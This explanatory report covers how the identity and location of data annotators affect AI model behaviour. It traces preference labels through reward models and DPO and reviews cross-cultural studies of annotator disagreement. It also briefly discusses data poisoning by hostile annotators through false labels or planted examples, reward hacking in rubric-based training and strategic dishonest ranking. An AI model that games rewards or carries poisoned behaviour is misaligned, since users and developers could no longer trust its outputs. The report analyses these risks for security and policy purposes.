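# How the identity and location of data annotators affect AI model behaviour and security

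## Who labels AI data, and how a label reaches the model

Data annotation is the human work of writing, ranking, labelling and grading the examples that developers use to train and test AI models. A developer first trains a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to predict text from an enormous body of writing, without using annotators. In a second stage, called post-training, the developer adjusts the model using much smaller datasets in which annotators have shown or judged what a good answer looks like. Annotators live in many countries, and most work as contractors for annotation vendors, companies that recruit them and sell their work to AI developers.

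That last fact has turned an obscure kind of contract work into a policy issue. The main questions are whether a model takes on the values of the people who labelled its data, and whether an annotator who serves a hostile state could damage a model or learn secrets from the work. The answers depend largely on what an annotator can put into the process, how much of that input survives in the finished model, and how many other people label the same item.

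### What annotators produce

The simplest data that annotators produce is demonstration data. An annotator reads a prompt and writes a good answer, and the developer trains the model to imitate it. Preference data records which of two model answers an annotator judged better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) observes that such judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025), a theoretical study of hostile annotators, notes that a person who writes demonstrations can craft the text the model will imitate. An annotator who compares answers has less control and, in the most realistic case, can change only which answer is marked as better.

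A rubric is a written list of criteria that a person or a model uses to grade an answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual way to calculate the score. Each criterion has a weight, positive for something the answer should contain and negative for a fault. A language model marks each criterion as present or absent. The score is the weight earned by meeting positive criteria and avoiding faults, divided by the sum of all the weights, ignoring minus signs. For example, a rubric for a medical question might have three criteria: names the right drug (5), states the dose (3), and recommends a dangerous combination (−2). An answer that names the drug, omits the dose and avoids the combination scores (5 + 0 + 2)/10, or 0.7.

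Rubrics matter most in reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A reinforcement-learning environment is the simulated setting in which the model makes these attempts. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and start-ups for a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, give examples that include copies of Airbnb and Excel and code repositories with a bug to fix. Each task pairs an instruction with a grader, which may be an automatic test, such as checking whether the repaired code runs, or a model applying a rubric.

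### One comparison, from the task screen to the model

The chip maker NVIDIA has published a fairly full account of how it collected one large set of preference data. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took prompts from two public collections of chatbot conversations and generated two answers to each, using two different models from a pool of 17. They wrote guidelines, and then one vendor, Scale AI, recruited annotators for general, scientific and coding tasks, while another, Translated, recruited them for tasks in languages other than English.

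The annotator read the conversation and both answers, then picked one of six grades, from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). There was no middle grade, but the annotator could reject both answers as invalid. The annotator also justified the choice in one or two sentences of English. The project's rules allowed web searches and forbade AI tools. Under the guidelines, annotators working in languages other than English had to mark down answers in the wrong language, and those grading code had to look for comments and an established coding style.

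For quality control, three to five people label each item independently. NVIDIA's team discarded any item that at least one annotator had called invalid. For each remaining item, it kept the three labels closest to one another and averaged them, or discarded the item if those three were more than two points apart. If five annotators enter +2, +2, +1, −1 and −3, this rule keeps the first three labels and their average rounds to +2, so the final label doesn't reflect the two people who preferred the first answer. The rule removes a lone honest dissenter's label just as it removes a lone saboteur's. It also makes annotators appear to agree more than they did. The team reports a weighted Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.89, and credits the filtering for part of it.

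Scale AI's annotators tended to give strong ratings, near −2 or +2, while ratings from Translated's annotators clustered around zero. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to judge more strongly, though the prompts in other languages may simply have been easier. If they are right, an outsider might mistake the effect of a vendor's training for a national difference.

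The label now helps to train a reward model, a model that predicts which answers annotators would prefer. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(y preferred to z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z))))

Here y and z are two answers to the same prompt, r(y) and r(z) are the scores that the reward model gives them, exp is the exponential function, and P is the predicted probability that an annotator prefers y. P depends only on the gap between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead for y gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. If 70 of 100 annotators preferred y, and the reward model could fit that one comparison exactly, the gap would be about 0.85, the natural logarithm of 70/30.

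In the final step the developer trains the language model itself, which researchers call the policy. It should earn high reward without straying too far from the model it started as, because the reward model's scores become unreliable on answers unlike those it learned from. The whole procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Rafailov and colleagues write its ideal result as follows:

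π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, and π(y | x) is the probability that the trained model gives answer y to it. π_ref(y | x) is the same probability for the starting model, called the reference model. The reward r(x, y) is the score written r(y) above, with the prompt now included. β is a positive number that sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The larger it is, the closer the trained model stays to the reference model and the less the reward influences it. Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one.

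If the starting model was equally likely to give y and z, and β is 0.5, the earlier gap of 0.85 makes the trained model about 5.4 times as likely to give y as z. A 70–30 split among annotators therefore becomes roughly 84–16 in the model. Actual training only approximates this ideal, and the result depends on β, but the calculation shows how training can amplify a majority preference.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which keeps the same mathematical objective but drops the separate reward model. It substitutes the second formula into the first and trains the language model directly on the annotators' comparisons.

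### The labellers behind InstructGPT

OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) was an early general-purpose assistant built with RLHF, and people still cite its annotators when they argue about whose values models reflect. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork. Nineteen answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. Their reported nationalities were 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American, and 5% each Albanian, Brazilian, Canadian, Colombian, Indian, Uruguayan and Zimbabwean.

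These percentages fit 18 replies: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person (5%) from each of the other seven countries. The table therefore covers fewer than half of the team. It describes one small group in the past and is a poor basis for claims about annotators in general. OpenAI's previous survey, of 21 labellers for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), found that they were more likely to be White and American than this group.

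OpenAI took several steps to narrow the differences among these people before they labelled anything. Candidates sat a screening test, and the researchers favoured those who agreed with the researchers' own labels, both in flagging sensitive text and in ranking answers. OpenAI also addressed national habits in its written instructions for the final evaluations, telling labellers that "football" should not mean American football and that "the president" need not be the American one. It told labellers to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when evaluating the finished models. Ouyang and colleagues therefore describe InstructGPT as fitted to the researchers' preferences as well as the labellers'.

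Even so, two labellers agreed only about 73% of the time, and to save money, most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each. Where two people would have disagreed, only the view of whoever received the task entered the data. Each contractor also supplied a large share of the data. The reward-model data covered about 33,000 prompts, or some 800 per contractor if the team split them evenly, with four to nine answers to rank for each prompt. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

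To test how much individual labellers mattered, the researchers divided them into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested the models on the fifth. Accuracy fell from 72.4% on the labellers whose data had gone into training to 69.6% on the others. The small drop is somewhat reassuring, but all five groups belonged to one screened team working from the same instructions.

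### The market in 2025 and 2026

The industry has since grown far beyond a team of 40. Hovde (2025), in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, estimates that each leading laboratory spends roughly $1 billion a year on annotation. When Meta paid $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, some of the vendor's other customers began to doubt its neutrality and look for alternatives. NVIDIA's preference data came from more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Annotators needed a relevant degree for the scientific tasks and experience as a software engineer for the coding tasks.

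Demand has moved towards such specialists. Mercor, a San Francisco vendor that began as a recruitment platform, says about 30,000 professionals now work through it each week. bianet's *Humans in the machine* reports that an AI avatar interviews applicants on video and that the company claims to accept only 1% to 2% of them. Al Bayan's Arabic-language report *الراتب 1000 دولار في الساعة.. لماذا يخشى أصحاب هذه الوظائف من المستقبل؟* puts average pay at about $105 an hour at Mercor and about $50 for general tasks such as checking search results. A psychiatrist could earn up to $350.

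凤凰网's Chinese-language feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) follows a laid-off marketing writer under the pseudonym Katya. Mercor required a background check and monitoring software on her computer. She then joined several hundred people who were inventing questions that users might ask a chatbot, writing ideal answers, and listing in detail what made an answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result. This daily work differs from that of OpenAI's contractors, who ranked summaries about parrots. Katya's managers referred to the AI developer only as "the client".

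The established vendors (Mercor, Surge, Handshake, Turing) now sell environments alongside their older products. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly quoted prices of $200 to $2,000 per task. AI developers are also building more environments in-house, partly to avoid paying the vendor's margin and partly to keep their training priorities confidential.

Language models now do much of the grading. *Judging the Judges* (2026) calls this the dominant method of evaluation. Some developers of preference data replaced human annotators with GPT-4 as early as 2023, but Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4 tends to favour its own answers and those of models trained to resemble it. They also observe that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI still hire human specialists despite having the strongest models.

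### Who gained influence and who lost it

Individual annotators who compare answers are generally losing influence. A contractor on the InstructGPT project ranked answers to hundreds of prompts alone. NVIDIA later kept three labels for each of about 40,000 items, or around 19 labels per annotator, and a label counted only if it was close to two other people's. In parts of coding and mathematics, automatic tests replace human judgement altogether. Workers who do not know the client's name will also struggle to use a label to target a particular company's model.

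People who write grading criteria have gained influence because an automated grader applies each criterion many times. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small training run using data with 402 prompts and an average of 7.4 expert-curated criteria per prompt, or about 3,000 criteria in all. On the run's stated settings, the model made eight attempts at each training prompt in each of five passes, so a mistaken or slanted criterion would have counted toward all of the roughly 40 scores for its prompt. Nobody had to label any of those attempts by hand, and the grading cost $12. The average training score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 before slipping back, a modest effect on a small model.

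Environment builders can influence models for even longer. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the AI industry, describes simulated websites as one-time purchases that developers reuse for future models, so a flaw in the grader can carry over to those models. When the work requires rare expertise, fewer colleagues can catch an error. One founder interviewed by Barber and Denain said experts were easy enough to hire, but managing them and checking their work was hard.

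This gain could be lost. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), models also wrote the rubrics, producing 7 to 20 criteria per prompt from reference answers, because human-written rubrics in medicine and science were scarce. Where that practice spreads, influence passes from the rubric writer to whoever supplied the reference answers and to the model that drafts the criteria. Influence may also become more concentrated. *Judging the Judges* notes that training setups usually rely on a single model as judge, so any bias in that model affects every score.

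### Identity, location and allegiance

The term "foreign annotators" conflates identity, location and allegiance. Identity includes a person's nationality, culture and politics. Four InstructGPT labellers were Bangladeshi, for example, but that does not reveal where they lived when they did the work. Location is where a person physically works. According to Hovde, the vendor Sapien has its headquarters in San Francisco but employs many of its labellers in China, so a vendor's address is a poor guide to where the labelling happens. Allegiance is whose interests a person's work serves, which may not match their identity or location. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimates that American vendors sell roughly half a billion dollars' worth of data to Chinese AI laboratories. An American consultant in Chicago who writes a rubric for slide presentations may therefore be improving a Chinese model, legally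 and perhaps without knowing it.

Identity matters mainly because annotators from different backgrounds can judge the same answer differently, even when they all follow the instructions in good faith. If these differences need a remedy, it lies in whom developers recruit and how they combine the labels. Allegiance matters because a hostile annotator, who could be of any nationality, can sabotage a model by deliberately entering false labels or planting harmful examples, a practice known as data poisoning.

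The remaining route is annotators' access to material that outsiders do not see: unreleased models' answers, a developer's grading criteria and sometimes users' own words. This material can leak even if every label is accurate. The risk depends on annotators' allegiance and also on their location, because a government can pressure people and seize equipment within its borders whatever the annotators want. In her second job for Mercor, Katya graded what appeared to be real conversations between a chatbot and its users, many of them apparently people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English.

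## Do annotators from different countries and groups judge differently?

Annotators from different countries judge some material differently on average, and so do annotators from the same country with different politics. The differences are clearest for insults, prejudice and manners. But people from the same country also disagree a great deal, so an annotator's nationality only weakly predicts how they will rate a particular item.

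Most of the evidence comes from studies of offensive language published between 2021 and 2024. Earlier researchers usually averaged a few people's ratings of each post and treated the result as the correct answer. Researchers in the newer studies kept every rating, along with information about who gave it, so they could look for patterns in the disagreement.

### Beliefs and race in an American sample

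In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans how offensive and how racist they found the same 15 posts. Five posts were anti-Black, five were harmless but written in African American English, and five contained swearing that didn't refer to any group. The annotators then answered questionnaires about their politics, views on free speech and racial attitudes.

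Black annotators rated the anti-Black posts slightly more offensive than White annotators did, with averages of 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5, a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations. Ratings were more strongly associated with annotators' beliefs than with their race. Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found the posts less offensive, with a correlation of −0.51, as did more conservative annotators, with a correlation of −0.37. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in ratings associated with each, about 26% for racist beliefs and 14% for politics. The gap between Black and White annotators would correspond to about 2% if the two groups were equal in size.

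Conservatives rated the posts in African American English as more toxic than liberals did, so they weren't more lenient on every kind of post. A developer therefore couldn't correct for the difference by adding a fixed amount to every conservative annotator's scores.

These correlations probably overstate the associations in ordinary annotation, since averaging each person's ratings over five similar posts reduces the noise in individual ratings. In a second study, closer to normal practice, Sap and colleagues had 173 annotators each rate a different selection from 571 posts. Racist beliefs were still associated with lower ratings of anti-Black posts, but more weakly, and the associations with politics, gender and race were no longer statistically significant. The team limited both studies to the United States because attitudes to race and politics vary so much around the world.

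### Comparisons across countries

For *D3CODE* (2024), Davani, Díaz and colleagues recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, which they grouped into eight regions. Each person rated 40 English-language social media comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". At least three people from every region rated each of the 4,554 comments. The researchers picked comments likely to divide people. Half came from material on which earlier raters had tended to disagree, and another 40% mentioned a religion, gender or sexual orientation.

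They then measured how much people agreed, beyond chance, with others in their own region and with people elsewhere. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, scores ran from 0.09 to 0.14 within regions and from 0.09 to 0.11 across them. In six of the eight regions, people agreed significantly more with others in their region than with outsiders. But North Americans, for example, scored only 0.14 among themselves and 0.11 with everyone else. In the region the team calls the Sinosphere, which includes China and South Korea, annotators agreed with outsiders as much as with one another.

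Moral values predicted agreement between annotators better than region did for some people and worse for others. Davani's team sorted all the annotators into six clusters by their answers to a questionnaire about values such as loyalty, equality and purity. Agreement within the most cohesive cluster was 0.18, higher than within any region. Members of the least cohesive cluster agreed less with each other (0.07) than with annotators outside it (0.10).

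For *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) asked 1,061 annotators from Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States to label 1,580 posts as hate or not hate. Five people from each country judged each post, and the majority view became that country's label. The five countries' labels matched on only 56.2% of the posts.

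Five-person panels would often differ even if culture had no effect, because one person changing their mind can change the panel's verdict. Lee's team checked this by pooling the 25 labels on each post and drawing pairs of random five-person panels from them. These pairs agreed on about 81% of posts, while real pairs of countries agreed on 78.8% on average, ranging from 83.7% for Australia and Britain to 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa.

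Splitting annotators by country therefore lowered agreement by about two percentage points on average, and by seven for the two countries that differed most. Both gaps are too large to be chance. They somewhat understate the effect of country, because the random panels mixed people from all five countries and so included some international disagreement. Even so, most of the disagreement between countries would also have appeared between randomly mixed panels.

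Some of the remaining disagreement came from differences in knowledge, not values. One post contained an Australian slur for Aboriginal people. The Australian, British and South African panels labelled it hate, while the American and Singaporean panels did not, perhaps because few of their members knew the word. Average agreement between countries was 80% on posts from an older, mostly American collection and 76% on posts the team gathered from the other four countries. Two of the researchers reviewed 400 disputed posts and attributed 44% of the disagreements to ambiguity, above all sarcasm, and 38% to subjective factors such as annotators' opinions on divisive topics.

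### Variation between countries and within them

A small invented example shows how two countries can differ clearly while nationality remains a poor predictor of anyone's rating. Suppose that 100 annotators in each of two countries rate the same comment from 1 (not offensive) to 5 (extremely offensive):

| | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 3 | Rated 4 | Rated 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
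| Country A | 10 | 20 | 30 | 25 | 15 | 3.15 |
| Country B | 20 | 30 | 25 | 15 | 10 | 2.65 |

The averages are half a point apart. If the two countries did not really differ, a gap this large would arise less than 1% of the time.

Variance, the average squared distance of the ratings from their overall mean, measures how spread out they are. It divides exactly into two parts:

total variance = variance between countries + average variance within countries

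In this example, the total variance in ratings is 1.54. Differences between countries account for 0.06 of it (about 4%), and differences among annotators from the same country account for the other 1.48 (96%). Guessing the overall average of 2.9 for every annotator would typically be wrong by 1.24 points, and guessing each country's own average would reduce that error only to 1.22. If we picked one annotator at random from each country, the one from the more lenient Country B would give the harsher rating 28% of the time.

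The gap could still matter a great deal to a developer. A developer who averages all 100 ratings and flags any comment that scores above 3 will flag this comment if the annotators are in Country A, but not if they are in Country B. Averaging cancels out individual quirks but preserves any tendency the group shares, so the gap can decide the final label even though it barely helps predict how one person will rate the comment.

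Averages can also hide differences in how groups judge. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, give an example from POPQUORN, a dataset in which people rated Reddit comments for offensiveness and workplace emails for politeness. Four men and four women rated an angry comment about laws on women's bodies, and the two groups' average ratings were identical. The men all chose points near the middle of the scale. Two of the women found the comment not offensive at all, one chose the midpoint, and one found it very offensive. A sample of eight people can't tell us much about men and women in general.

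### Predicting an individual's ratings

Inferring what one person will do from the average of their group is known as the ecological fallacy. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether information about social groups helps a model predict how individual annotators label toxic content. Their starting model learned from each annotator's own labels. Adding components that learned a separate pattern for each social group did not significantly improve its predictions.

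The same four researchers and two others repeated the test with large language models in *Beyond Demographics* (2025). They fine-tuned the models on five datasets of judgements, such as how intimate a tweet is or how polite an email is. Supplying the annotators' gender, age, race and education again did not significantly improve the predictions. Training on a person's own earlier annotations improved them by a relatively large margin.

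These results suggest that demographic attributes are a poor guide to an annotator's judgements, but they don't settle whether nationality is. *Beyond Demographics* covers only the four attributes recorded in all its datasets, and nationality wasn't one of them. The closest evidence is the international data from Davani's team, where region improved agreement only slightly.

Other researchers have found that background helps under particular conditions. *When Does Demographic Information Help?* (Cai and Zafarani, 2026) compared hate-speech models that saw only the text with models that also saw the annotator's demographics. It scored them by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen hateful item above a randomly chosen harmless one, given here as a percentage, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Adding demographics changed the score by between −0.01 and +1.28 points in the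 four main comparisons.

The largest gain, from 64.7 to 66.0, came when annotators had mostly agreed about the training posts but disagreed about the test posts. When the researchers shuffled the demographics among annotators, the score fell slightly instead, so the gain depended on who had given which label.

Cai and Zafarani then built a model that relies mainly on the text and uses annotators' demographics only when the text leaves the prediction uncertain. On POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings, this raised one model's score from 71.6 to 75.7. On a much larger hate-speech dataset, it added only 0.3 points. Knowing an annotator's background seems to help most with borderline posts, where a reader has to infer what the writer meant.

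Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable result in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*. Their model sends each rating through specialised subnetworks according to the annotator's demographics. On a toxicity dataset with more than 17,000 annotators, it outperformed every model it was compared with for every demographic group. But the model also learned a profile of each annotator, and 40% of the annotators in that dataset appeared in both the training and test data. Part of its success may therefore come from learning annotators' personal habits rather than the effects of their demographics.

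The two bodies of evidence are compatible. Group differences exist, and a well-designed model can detect some of them, but an annotator's past ratings are far more informative than their demographic profile. A developer who wants to know how a particular contractor judges insults would learn more from a trial batch of labels than from the contractor's nationality.

### Which tasks depend most on identity

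Annotators from different regions disagree most about comments on social groups. For each comment, Davani's team measured the spread of the eight regions' majority ratings. The average spread was 0.47 for comments that mentioned a religion, gender or sexual orientation, 0.41 for the general sample of contentious comments, and 0.31 for comments that expressed a moral sentiment.

Regions don't always divide in familiar ways. A majority of raters found a complaint about transgender athletes offensive in North America, Latin America, Oceania and the Arab region, but not in Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa, the Sinosphere or the Indian region. However, each region had only a handful of raters per comment, so a couple of people could have changed a region's result.

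The wording of the question also matters. Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, compared several moderation datasets. In two of them, about six people rated each post on a five-point scale. Annotators were unanimous on 36% of posts when the question was about violence, but on only 2% when it was about hate speech. Violence is easier to recognise than hatred, but the posts also differed, so the question may not explain the whole gap.

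Strong disagreement doesn't always mean that background is responsible. Xu's team compiled figures for POPQUORN, for the large toxicity dataset, and for DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each rated the safety of the same 350 conversations with a chatbot. Agreement here is Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement beyond chance:

| Task | Annotators | Items | Agreement | Influence of background, as Xu and colleagues describe it |
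|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness of workplace emails (POPQUORN) | 506 | 3,718 | 0.44 | Strong, especially race |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments (POPQUORN) | 262 | 1,500 | 0.29 | Notable, especially age and occupation |
| Toxicity of online comments | 17,172 | 107,620 | 0.27 | Strong, especially age |
| Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES) | 123 | 350 | 0.24 | Weak |

People agreed most about politeness, but their background strongly influenced the disagreement that remained. They agreed least about safety, where background had little influence. Xu and colleagues suspect that harm is complicated to judge. If so, clearer instructions or more time would improve safety ratings more than a more diverse panel would.

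Personal advice may be another area where identity matters little. For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) asked 550 people to choose between two courses of action in 2,262 everyday dilemmas, with ten people judging each one. Each dilemma tested one of four traits: empathy, assertiveness, impulsiveness or control of one's emotions. In one, someone has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland but hasn't checked their savings or work schedule, and all ten people advised waiting.

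The groups chose actions that expressed these traits at very similar rates. Raters from England, from the United States and from all other countries combined each picked the empathetic action 42% of the time. The widest gap between English and American raters was four percentage points, on controlling emotions. Age made a slightly bigger difference in one case, with raters under 35 choosing the empathetic action 47% of the time, compared with 41% or 42% for older groups.

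This is reassuring about England and the United States but a weak test of nationality in general, because all the other countries shared a single category with only about 7% of the ratings. The percentages are also averages over hundreds of dilemmas, so two groups could both favour empathy 42% of the time but in quite different situations.

Tasks with an answer that anyone can check are at the far end of the range. The sum of two numbers is the same in every country, and a program either passes a fixed set of tests or fails them. Annotators may differ in skill or care, but their values can hardly affect the correct label. This follows from the nature of the tasks, and none of the studies above measured it.

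Even tasks that seem objective can depend on who judges them. NVIDIA asked its coding annotators to consider comments and programming style, which are matters of taste and training. Some test questions that seem factual also depend on local knowledge, which is a problem for model evaluation.

### What else differs between countries

In these studies, annotators from different countries usually differ in other ways too. Lee and colleagues recruited their Australian, British and South African annotators through the crowdsourcing platform Prolific, their Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, and their Singaporeans through Tictag. Singapore's labels differed most from the rest, but culture, Tictag's user base and its working habits could each have contributed.

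The platform can't fully explain the differences, because British and American annotators came from different platforms and still agreed more often than random panels did. But British and South African annotators, who both differed sharply from the Singaporeans, came from the same platform, and the Singaporeans came from another. The countries probably do differ, but the size of Singapore's gap is uncertain.

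Davani's team may have understated the differences between countries, because it used only English comments and accepted only people who rated themselves highly proficient in English. In Brazil or Egypt, such people may be more educated or more exposed to American media than other people there.

On the other hand, weak comprehension could make countries look more different. About 6% of the time, annotators in North America, Oceania and Western Europe answered that they did not understand a comment, compared with about 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and the Sinosphere. The regions with the most native English speakers are unlikely to have understood least, so some annotators elsewhere may have guessed instead of admitting confusion. The researchers could remove only the answers of those who admitted it.

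Pay can affect who takes part. Lee's team aimed to be fair by paying everyone more than £9 an hour, but that is worth far more in South Africa than in Britain. The same rate might attract students in one country and experienced professionals in another. Davani's team tied pay to local rules and market rates, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because online piecework may still appeal to different kinds of people in different economies.

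Instructions also vary between studies, and looser ones leave annotators more room to draw on their own background. Sap and colleagues deliberately let annotators apply their own idea of what was offensive. Davani's team gave half of its annotators a definition of extremely offensive language and let the other half decide for themselves. Lee's team required all annotators to read definitions and examples of hate speech before starting.

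Commercial projects tend to give annotators less room to differ. OpenAI's screening of labellers and NVIDIA's removal of outlying labels probably make national differences smaller in real training data than in these studies, but neither would remove a tendency that most of the selected annotators share.

These studies can't separate identity from location. Davani's team recruited people by where they lived. Lee's team required annotators to be citizens and residents of a country and to have spent most of their lives there. We can't tell from either study whether an Egyptian who moves to Toronto would keep rating comments like people in Cairo or start rating them like people in Toronto.

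## How training turns differences in labels into differences in behaviour

Training can turn a modest disagreement between two groups of annotators into a large difference in how a model behaves. This depends on how hard the developer trains on the labels and on whether annotators see answers that differ on the points where the groups disagree. When researchers trained separate models on different groups' ratings, the models differed only slightly, and several of the researchers' technical choices had a larger effect than which group gave the ratings.

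### Two groups and one pair of answers

Suppose a model can reply to a request for advice with a blunt answer, y, or a tactful one, z. Annotators in group A prefer y 80% of the time, and those in group B prefer it 30% of the time. If group A supplies 70% of the labels, the pooled preference for y is

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65

The reward model has no information about who gave which label, so it fits a single score gap to the pooled figure. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap is ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62. Dividing the formula for the ideal trained model's probability of y by the one for z then gives

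odds of y over z after training = odds before training × exp(reward gap / β)

where β, as before, sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With equal starting odds and a β of 0.1, the trained model picks y about 99.8% of the time. If group A supplies only 30% of the labels, the pooled preference falls to 45%, the gap becomes −0.20, and the model picks y about 12% of the time. No annotator has changed their mind. The developer has only hired a different mix of people.

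The table shows how the result depends on β:

| Labels from group A | Pooled preference for y | Model picks y, β = 1 | Model picks y, β = 0.5 | Model picks y, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45% | 45% | 40% | 12% |
| 40% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 70% | 65% | 65% | 78% | 99.8% |

The reward gap is the logarithm of the annotators' odds, so training raises those odds to the power 1/β. When β is 1, the model reproduces the annotators' split. Smaller values exaggerate the split, and a β of 0.1 raises the odds to the power 10.

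The mix of annotators matters most when the pool's preferences are almost evenly divided. Raising group A's share from 35% to 45% moves the pooled preference for y from 47.5% to 52.5%, and the model goes from picking y 27% of the time to 73%. Raising the share from 70% to 80% hardly changes the model's behaviour, because it already picks y almost every time.

The amplification happens because a model trained to maximise reward gains nothing by mixing its answers. It earns 0.62 more every time it gives y instead of z, so without a penalty the best strategy would be to give y every time, whether 51% or 99% of annotators preferred it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that, in reinforcement learning generally, the goal of maximising average reward creates the pressure towards a single outcome, and the penalty only counteracts it. *Binary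 Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for tasks where an answer is either valid or invalid. As β shrinks and the penalty weakens, any advantage in reward eventually outweighs closeness to the starting model.

The starting model still matters, because training multiplies its odds instead of replacing them. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes the result as the original model tilted exponentially by the reward. In the example with a 65% preference, the tilt multiplies the odds of y by about 490. If the starting model gave y once for every million times it gave z, the trained model would still give y about once for every 2,000 times it gave z.

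The same arithmetic applies to DPO. Real training won't match these percentages, partly because one reward model has to fit thousands of prompts and can't reproduce the split on each.

### More than two answers

A chatbot can answer most prompts in many ways, and a simple majority doesn't always decide which answer scores highest. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analysed what happens when something that affects the labels is missing from the reward model's input. They call this hidden context, and the annotator's identity is one of their main examples. They prove that the reward model then ranks answers by their Borda count, a score borrowed from a well-known voting rule:

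Borda count of an answer = its average probability of beating the other answers

Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers y, z, w, and 40% rank them z, w, y. A majority prefers y to each of the others. But y's Borda count is 0.60, while z's is (0.40 + 1.00)/2 = 0.70, because 40% prefer z to y and everyone prefers z to w. The reward model therefore ranks z first. Without w, y would have won by 60 to 40, so whoever chooses the candidate answers can change the winner even if annotators' preferences stay the same.

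The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs of answers drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model flexible enough to fit any pattern of scores. Real projects meet none of these conditions exactly, so the Borda count is best treated as an approximation.

Comparisons also leave out how strongly each person feels. Siththaranjan's team imagines a chatbot that helps students apply to college and learns from its users' preferences. Most users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that reading about the grant leaves 80% of users one unit worse off and 20% of users 20 units better off. Users gain 3.2 units on average, but the comparisons favour leaving the grant out by 80 to 20, so training makes the chatbot mention it less.

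Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that populations with different average benefits can produce the same comparisons, so no method can always avoid this problem using comparisons alone. They acknowledge that ignoring strength of feeling also has an advantage, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Annotators can also gain from ranking answers dishonestly under Borda counting. In the three-answer example, the 60% who like y best could make it win by ranking z last. That would cut z's score to 0.40, below y's 0.60. But they would need to coordinate and correctly guess how everyone else was ranking the answers.

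### Models trained on different groups' ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, tested how the mix of annotators affects actual models. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five responses to prompts about gender on five qualities: toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 prompt-response pairs.

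The responses came from a small model without safety filtering, and the researchers told it to write some of them as a believer in patriarchy or as an empathetic person. The responses therefore varied widely, and some were plainly offensive. People who rated the same response disagreed about 85% of the time.

Average ratings differed between some groups. The odds of a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower for men than for women. The odds of a higher rating for emotional awareness were about 27% higher for conservatives than for liberals, and 44% higher for Black participants than for White ones. These percentages describe odds, so the differences in probability are smaller. If half of women agreed that a response was toxic, 18% lower odds would mean that roughly 45% of men did.

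The researchers then used DPO to train separate models on each group's ratings, with equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. They repeated this with seven starting models and had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, score the trained models' answers from 0 to 1. The pooled results were:

| Ratings used for training | Quality scored | Difference between the trained models |
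|---|---|---|
| Liberals or conservatives | Emotional awareness | 0.049 higher with liberals' ratings |
| White or Black participants | Emotional awareness | 0.046 higher with White participants' ratings |
| Women or men | Toxicity | 0.035 lower with women's ratings |

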